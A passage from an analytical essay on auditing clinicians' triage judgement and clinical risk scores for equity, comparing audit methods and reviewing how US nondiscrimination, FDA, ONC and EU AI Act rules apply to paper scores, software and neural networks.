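Other studies show disparities for particular patients or steps of care. *Racial/Ethnic differences in emergency department triage assignment among visits for substance use* reports that Black patients with a substance use disorder had lower odds of being triaged as urgent than White patients after adjustment. At one hospital, *Emergency Department Wait Times for Urgent Evaluation by Race, Ethnicity, and Language* found longer waits for Black, Hispanic and non-English-speaking patients. But a study of more than 30,000 visits in Jerusalem, *Sex Differences in Time to Triage in the Emergency Department*, found no meaningful difference in how long women and men waited for triage. Together, these studies are good evidence that triage often works less well for Black patients in the United States. The evidence for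 Hispanic patients and for women is less consistent, and none of the studies can fully separate a nurse's error from a difference in illness.

### Four ways to audit judgement

If clinicians wrote down a probability before they knew the outcome, their judgement would become something like a score, and an auditor could check its calibration and C statistic in each group. An ESI level is a rough version of this, which is why Sax and colleagues could audit millions of decisions without interviewing anyone. But doctors rarely record probabilities, and having to do so may change how they think. The numbers for one doctor would also be small. If a doctor sees 400 patients with chest pain in a year and 5% have a blockage, there are 20 cases, perhaps eight of them women. Even if the doctor's estimates for women also add up to eight, the true calibration ratio could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.3.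 Such an audit can therefore assess a department but seldom an individual. Selective labels also remain a problem unless someone follows up the untested patients.

Matched vignettes give clinicians the same case with a different patient, so differences in illness can't explain differences in their decisions. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US doctors a video of an actor describing chest pain. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, both reading the same script. The doctors answered four questions about treatment and risk, then could change their answers after receiving advice from GPT-4, a language model.

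| Patient in the video | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% |

The doctors did better for the Black woman, although an earlier study with the same videos had found bias in doctors' answers. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching them on a video call. The advice helped both groups about equally, so the gap remained. The trial comes close to comparing clinicians and a language model on the same cases by patient group, but it mainly tests the clinicians. For two of the four questions, every doctor got the same prepared advice, so the trial could not show whether GPT-4 would have treated the two patients differently. With one case and one actor for each patient, the difference could even come from the acting. Vignettes allow clean comparisons, but they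 may not resemble the conditions of a crowded emergency department.

Studies of natural variation between clinicians, such as differences between shifts, use real patients and outcomes. Their comparisons are valid only if patients reach different clinicians more or less at random and those clinicians do not differ in other ways that affect health. They also need a lot of data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared shifts using 123,289 patients and still got imprecise estimates, so repeating the comparison separately for Black and Hispanic patients at one hospital might produce little useful evidence.

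The remaining method compares clinicians' decisions with a model's predictions, and it has two versions. In one, Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model to predict patients' outcomes, then looked for clinicians' decisions that did not fit the predictions. But clinicians may have information that the model lacks, so a disagreement is only a reason to investigate.

Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, instead trained a language model on records from a Bordeaux hospital to imitate the nurses. The model's triage levels agreed with the nurses' about as well as nurses in other studies agree with each other. They then rewrote 72,444 records, changing only the patient's sex. The model was 1.1 percentage points more likely to give the female version a less urgent level than the male version.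 In US records the difference was 2.2 points.

This does not contradict the finding that nurses in California under-triaged more men. Sax and colleagues counted real patients who later needed critical care, which men may need more often, whereas Guerra-Adames and colleagues compared two versions of the same patient. But a model that imitates nurses can have quirks that the nurses lack. Swapping the patient's sex in the Bordeaux records changed the triage level in 8.4% of them, though the changes mostly cancelled out. When the researchers swapped the sex by changing only the wording of the notes, the model tended to assign more urgent levels whether they changed men to women or women to men, by a margin about ten times the size of the main result. Something in the edited records besides the patient's sex was evidently affecting the model's output. Guerra-Adames and colleagues rightly say that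 their results suggest hypotheses about nurses but do not establish how nurses behave.

### The case for equal evaluation

The argument for evaluating clinicians' judgement as well as scores and models has four premises:

1. A wrong decision harms a patient just as much when a person makes it as when a formula does.
2. Clinicians, like formulas, may make more mistakes about some groups than others.
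3. Nobody can tell whether a tool is an improvement without comparing it with what it replaces, which is often a clinician's judgement.
4. Researchers can measure judgement well enough to learn something from it.

If all four are true, medicine has the same reason to check judgement for equity as to check a score.

The first premise is hard to deny as a claim about harm. Someone might add that prejudice wrongs a patient in a way that a badly fitted weight in a score or model does not, but that would be a reason to examine clinicians more closely. The triage studies support the second premise, at least for Black patients in the United States.

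The third premise matters most for the choice between tools. Suppose an audit finds that a new model misses 20% of heart attacks in women and 10% in men. If doctors miss 35% in women and 15% in men, the model is better for both and halves the gap. If doctors miss 12% in each, the model is worse for women and creates a gap that did not exist. The same audit result would therefore support adopting the model in the first case and rejecting it in the second.

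*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested five language models for triage on emergency records, swapping the patient's sex. Every model changed the triage level it assigned in more than 5% of cases, and one did so in 43.8%. In another, DeepSeek-V3.1, the changes disadvantaged women about twice as often as men. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes an earlier test in which nine language models changed their recommendations with a patient's race, income or housing for no medical reason. These results are good reason for caution about the models, but they do not show that nurses are fairer, because the same nurse cannot assess the same patient once as a man and once as a woman.

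In *EQUITRIAGE*, the best model matched the nurses' triage level in only 44.3% of cases. It assigned 1.6% of patients to the most urgent level, while nurses assigned 16.8%. This comparison treats the nurses' levels as correct, so if nurses under-triage a group, a model that corrects them will be scored as less accurate than one that copies them.

Doubts about equal evaluation usually concern the fourth premise. Each method of auditing judgement has a serious weakness. Vignette studies can rule out differences in illness, which hospital records cannot, but only the records can show what happens on a busy night. If both methods agree, they support a much stronger conclusion than either could alone.

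### Objections and replies

One objection is that clinical judgement is not one fixed rule. A score gives the same answer for the same inputs, so its past performance is some evidence of its future performance. Doctors differ from one another, get tired and learn. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that more experienced doctors tested fewer patients and matched their tests more closely to risk. A measurement of "clinical judgement" therefore averages over many different rules, and next year's staff may use others.

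That is true, but patients face the same mixture, because they don't know who will be on duty when they arrive. An emergency department can measure how its staff perform as a group, and large differences between them are useful to know about. The objection is stronger when applied to correcting bias. A developer can recalibrate a score that underestimates risk in women, but a hospital can't adjust its doctors' judgement in the same way. Joseph and colleagues note that there is little evidence that implicit bias training improves decisions or outcomes.

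Scale is a reason to treat models differently from doctors. A faulty model repeats its error wherever hospitals install it, as the care-management software did, while a prejudiced doctor harms their own patients and a colleague may disagree. This justifies checking widely used models first, and before anyone relies on them. But the same reasoning applies equally to a simple score on a website that thousands of doctors consult. Human errors can also be widespread when doctors learn from the same textbooks. In Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study, doctors as a group gave too much weight to the same familiar symptoms.

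Clinicians can also explain themselves and take responsibility, which no formula can do. A patient can ask a nurse why she has to wait, and the nurse may notice a mistake while answering. John Zerilli and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), doubt that human explanations are that revealing. People have limited insight into how they reach decisions, and the reasons they give afterwards may not be the ones they acted on. Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics hold algorithms to a standard of transparency that human decision-makers do not meet.

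Their argument about explanation could support asking either less of algorithms or more of people. For equity, asking more of people seems better, because even a sincere explanation from every nurse in California would not have revealed an 18% difference in relative risk across millions of visits. Finding it required counting. A conversation can still correct an individual decision when a count cannot, for example if the patient mentions a symptom the nurse had missed. Responsibility matters too, but it usually begins after someone has noticed the harm, and clinicians' legal duties are a separate question.

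In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that discrimination can be easier to detect in algorithms than in people, provided that the law requires developers to keep their data and make them available. An investigator can inspect what an algorithm was built to predict and which data it learned from, and can run it again with one input changed. With a person, the investigator often has only the decision and a stated reason. The legal condition matters because outsiders seldom get the kind of data that Obermeyer and colleagues had for the care-management software, and a secret model may be harder to examine than a nurse whose decisions are all in the hospital's records.

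The last objection is that measurement takes time. Nurses who record probabilities have less time for patients, and researchers need doctors to review cases. Sax and colleagues reviewed more than 400 records to develop their definitions and another 200 to check them. A computer could then apply the definitions to every visit, with very little extra work per decision. Measurement can also distort care. If a hospital penalises nurses for under-triage, they can protect themselves by rating everyone as urgent, and truly urgent patients will wait longer. Any audit of triage should therefore report both under-triage and over-triage. The time required is a good reason to begin with frequent and dangerous decisions such as these, and to leave many minor ones unmeasured.

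### One duty, different methods

Clinical judgement and formulas should be evaluated equally, but the methods can differ. A developer can test a score on stored records before anyone uses it and publish its calibration for every large group. Nobody can test a new doctor that way, and individual doctors' error rates by patient race would be mostly noise. A hospital can reasonably track clinicians' recorded decisions across a department, use vignettes to investigate a suspicious pattern, and compare shifts when it has enough patients.

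A hospital considering a new tool should combine the two kinds of evaluation. It could run the tool for several months without showing clinicians the results, have them record their own estimates for the same patients, and then compare missed cases, false alarms and calibration by group. Tweedy and colleagues did much of this with P-WIN, but did not report the staff's predictions by race. Since most tools advise clinicians without replacing them, the hospital would then need to compare clinicians' decisions with and without the tool's advice, as Goh and colleagues did with a single invented patient.

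## What the law requires of paper scores, software and clinicians

The law rarely requires hospitals to run the evaluations described so far. The duties that apply to a tool depend on the country, whether the tool runs on a computer, and how urgent the decision is. The same US civil rights rule covers a five-item paper score and a neural network that informs the same decision, but the rules on medical software and AI often treat them differently.

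### A civil rights rule that covers paper

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024) defines as "any automated or non-automated tool, mechanism, method, technology, or combination thereof" used to support clinical decisions. The definition covers paper scores such as CURB-65 as well as neural networks.

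An organisation covered by the rule:

- must not discriminate through its use of these tools;
- must make reasonable, ongoing efforts to find out which of its tools have inputs that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability;
- must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it finds.

The ban took effect in July 2024, and organisations had until May 1, 2025 to comply with the other two requirements. The duties fall on the organisation that uses the tool, not on whoever developed it. A summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, gives hospitals, health care providers and insurers as examples of these organisations.

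According to the National Law Review, the rule grew out of concern about bias in the AI that states used in their crisis standards of care during the pandemic. But many of those standards relied on SOFA, a point score that involves no AI, so it made sense for the rule to cover such tools too.

The rule is still in force, although a federal court struck down other parts of the same regulation in October 2025 to the extent that they treated gender-identity discrimination as sex discrimination. A Federal Register notice (2026) lists the affected provisions. The section on decision support tools is not among them, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) says the remaining provisions still apply. Its Office for Civil Rights can investigate, require an organisation to remedy discrimination, and begin the process of cutting off federal funds. It can also require remedies for people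 who would have received care if the discrimination had not occurred, much as the transplant network restored lost waiting time to Black kidney candidates.

### Looking for inputs instead of errors

The duty to search for risky tools depends on a tool's inputs, not on its errors. This makes the duty easy to carry out, but the search can miss the scores that most need checking. The old MELD score for liver disease put women at a disadvantage, but a search for tools that use sex would have missed it because sex was not an input. The same search would find MELD 3.0, which uses sex to correct part of that disadvantage. SOFA has no input for race, sex or age, though a lawyer might argue that its measurements of organ failure measure disability.

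The ban on discrimination covers all these tools whatever their inputs, but a list of inputs does not show whether a tool's estimates are wrong for some group. A hospital could find every formula that includes age without ever checking calibration by race. The rule does not say how to measure discrimination in a tool's results, how large a gap is acceptable, or what counts as a reasonable effort.

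Of the instruments that Obra and colleagues surveyed, the duty therefore covers few because they use race, but many because they use age. It also covers some machine-learning models but not the simple scores they compete with. For example, the ward model eCARTv5 uses age, while the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) does not.

A cautious hospital might remove a sensitive input to avoid the duty, since removing it costs less than an audit. That could make the tool less fair. Hermsen and colleagues found that adding age to SOFA narrowed the difference in calibration between Black and White patients. The rule does not require anyone to delete age, and "reasonable efforts" could mean testing the score and keeping the input.

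### When the FDA treats a score as a device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Congress exempted certain decision support software in 2016. The FDA revised its interpretation of that exemption on January 6, 2026, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley. On January 29, the agency replaced that version with its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The guidance is not legally binding, but it describes which software the agency intends to regulate. It does not cover scores that doctors add up on paper.

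Software is exempt if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as an electrocardiogram trace.
2. It uses ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, a blood pressure reading or a laboratory result.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to health professionals and does not replace their judgement. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify.
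4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

None of these conditions limits the number of inputs or the type of formula. For the fourth, the FDA recommends that developers describe the inputs, method, data and validation results in plain language, however complex the software is. The methods the FDA mentions range from expert panels to machine learning, so a well-documented neural network could in principle qualify.

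The guidance also gives an example of an opaque model that the FDA would regulate as a device. The software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. Doctors have time to consider the advice, but they are not told enough about which information the software takes from the patient's record or which variables most influenced the result. They also lack details of the training data, such as the patients' ethnicity and breast density, so they cannot judge whether the results apply to their own patients.

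A short formula can easily meet the fourth condition, unless the decision is urgent. In one of its examples, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it. The agency's reason is that people tend to rely too much on automated advice (automation bias), especially when they have no time to consider other information.

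A program that analyses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings and alerts staff to a deteriorating patient is also a device. Software that calculates NEWS and sends urgent alerts could therefore be a device too, even though a nurse can add up the same points on a chart without involving the FDA. NEWS readings may be hours apart, so they may not count as a pattern, and the FDA says there is no sharp line between a pattern and single measurements. Even so, an alert that calls for urgent action would probably fail the fourth condition.

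The exemption is based on the assumption that doctors can judge a recommendation if they can see how the software produced it. They may notice a wrong input or an unusual patient this way, but they cannot tell from the formula and one patient's data that a score overestimates risk by 20% in Korean patients. The FDA recommends that developers describe how well their data represent different groups and disclose any groups in which performance is untested or varies widely. As with the TRIPOD+AI reporting checklist, though, a developer may be able to comply by disclosing that nobody has tested the score in some group. If the software meets the other conditions, the FDA will not review it as a device.

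### A disclosure rule about to end

US rules on electronic health records have also required developers to disclose information about predictive tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, runs a voluntary certification programme for record software. Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, according to the medical blog article *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026).

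Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to make 31 facts available about each predictive tool they supply with the software. These include who developed and funded the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. Developers must also manage each tool's risks.

The requirement covers more than machine learning. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) describes the category as including AI-based systems, and Nonalgorithmic gives a readmission risk score as an example. But the requirement applies only to tools supplied as part of certified software, which excludes pocket cards and separate websites that doctors open to calculate a score.

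ONC's HTI-5 final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ends both the disclosure and the risk management requirements on December 28, 2026. The Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, confirms the date. The proposed rule would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, as Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* explains. The final rule removes only 14, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026), but it still ends the disclosures about predictive tools.

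ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the repeal. Some pointed out that the disclosures mainly helped the hospital teams that buy tools and check their safety, not doctors at the bedside.

That objection is convincing, because the nondiscrimination rule requires hospitals to identify tools with sensitive inputs. A hospital can read the inputs of a published score, but it may depend on the vendor to disclose those of a commercial model. After December 28, it will have to negotiate for that information in its contract, and a small hospital may have little bargaining power.

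### Europe's definition of an AI system

The European Union's AI Act applies to a risk score only if the score counts as an AI system. A paper score does not, because the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) state that all AI systems are machine-based. A software version of the same score may not count either. *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems*, a summary by the law firm CMS, explains that the definition excludes systems that carry out rules defined solely by people, so an app that adds up SOFA points should fall outside it.

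Stevens & Bolton, another law firm, lists the four kinds of system that the guidelines exclude: certain systems for mathematical optimisation, basic data processing that follows fixed instructions, classical heuristics (rules of thumb based on experience), and simple prediction systems whose performance a basic method can match.

Scores based on regression are harder to classify. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) explains that the guidelines exclude systems that speed up or approximate long-established optimisation methods, and name linear and logistic regression as examples of such methods. Read broadly, this exclusion covers UTICalc, the logistic regression for urinary infections in children. But UTICalc estimates a child's risk and does not approximate an optimisation method, and the example in CMS's summary involves satellite telecommunications.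 UTICalc's weights also came from fitting a formula to data, so its rules were not defined by people alone.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties takes the narrower view of the exclusion. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* argues that logistic regression falls within the Act when it helps make decisions about people, such as whether they are eligible for public benefits. It also argues that the guidelines contradict the Act's own explanation of an AI system, which emphasises the ability to infer. This seems the better reading for a clinical score, since the score's effect on a patient does not depend on which method produced its weights.

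Under the broad reading, the Act would also apply different rules to tools that do the same job. It could exempt Ko and colleagues' logistic regression for blood clots but would still apply to their boosted trees, which ranked patients about equally well.

Long use also counts in favour of exclusion. *AI Act AI system definition and insurance* explains that many years of established use is one sign that a system performs only basic data processing. Long use is a poor guide to whether a medical score needs checking, though it may help distinguish old software from new AI. Researchers tested the Pooled Cohort Equations and MELD years after they came into use, and found errors that affected some groups more than others.

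Falling outside the AI Act does not exempt software from other laws, such as those on medical devices.

### CURB-65 in three forms

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate which pneumonia patients are likely to die. It could print the CURB-65 score on a card, put it in an app for doctors, or install a neural network that uses hundreds of items from the patient's record.

| Rule | Card | App | Neural network |
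|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on discrimination | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| US duty to identify and reduce risk | Applies, because age is an input | Applies, because age is an input | Applies if an input measures age, sex, race or another protected trait |
| FDA device rules | Not covered by the software guidance | Probably exempt if the decision is not urgent | Exempt only if it meets all four conditions |
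| US disclosure rule, until December 28, 2026 | Does not apply | Applies only if the app is a predictive tool within certified software | Applies if supplied with certified software |
| EU AI Act definition | Outside | Probably outside | Inside |

How the FDA treats the app depends mainly on how doctors use it. Its inputs are a laboratory result, single readings of vital signs and facts that a doctor can check, so they count as ordinary medical information. A doctor deciding whether a stable patient can go home may have time to review all five points, but an app that tells staff to move a patient to intensive care immediately would probably be a device. The FDA draws a similar line for lung transplant software. It would not enforce device requirements if the software estimates deaths within 90 days or a year for planning, but it would regulate software that predicts deaths in hospital from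 near real-time readings to guide immediate action.

If a developer left age, sex and race out of the neural network, the hospital's duty to search for tools that use those variables would no longer cover it, even if the network could predict a patient's race from the rest of the record. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but someone would first have to notice that the network treated groups differently.

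No rule in the table requires a hospital to publish calibration by race or sex before it starts using any of the three versions.

### The doctor without a score

Even when no tool is involved, the US nondiscrimination law bars a hospital that receives federal money from letting its staff give a patient worse care because of race. But the hospital's duty to look for protected traits among a tool's inputs seems not to apply to unaided judgement, which is the clinical decision itself rather than a tool that supports it. The duty does apply to a written triage system such as the Emergency Severity Index, because the rule covers non-automated tools and methods. The hospital would have to check whether the index used a protected trait, but not whether nurses applied it equally well to every group.

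The FDA's guidance and the European definition cover software and machines, not a doctor's unaided decisions. The FDA's exemption treats the doctor's judgement as a safeguard against bad software, but doctors did little to correct the care-management software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

### Should complex models have heavier duties?

One argument for heavier duties on complex models is that outsiders often cannot test them. Any hospital with suitable records can calculate an old score for its past patients and compare the results across groups. It may need the vendor's permission, software and data to do the same with a commercial model. A duty to disclose would give the hospital the kind of information about the model it already has for a published score.

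Commercial models can also change after a hospital buys them, and their vendors may have interests that conflict with patients'. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals require the 31 facts again with every update. It also describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance and part of the vendors' pay comes from savings on denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinician review. These figures do not show how patient groups fared, and a simple rule could have denied just as many requests, but they are a reason to have someone other than the vendor check the results.

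Many old scores have no vendor, and the researchers who developed them may have retired. A law requiring developers to monitor these scores might therefore leave nobody responsible, whereas a company that sells a model can pay for monitoring.

The moral argument for equal duties is that a wrong decision does the same harm whatever produced it. There is also no sharp line between regression and machine learning, so a law that exempted some types of formula would give developers a reason to stay on the exempt side. They could then simplify a model even when the simpler version was less accurate for the groups it served worst.

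Heavier duties could also affect which tools hospitals choose. In Churpek and colleagues' study, eCARTv5 ranked patients more accurately than NEWS in every reported group. If the cost of compliance made hospitals keep NEWS, all those groups could be worse off, including the ones the law was meant to protect. That is a reason to keep the duties affordable, but not to abandon them, because a tool that ranks patients better overall can still be poorly calibrated for one group.

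The two arguments support different duties. Vendors of opaque or frequently updated models should have to disclose more, because hospitals cannot find the information themselves. But the duty to measure errors by patient group should be the same for a simple score as for a neural network when both guide the same decision. For old scores without an active developer, that duty would have to fall on the organisations that use them, which is where the US nondiscrimination rule already places responsibility. Small hospitals would need to pool their data to measure these errors.
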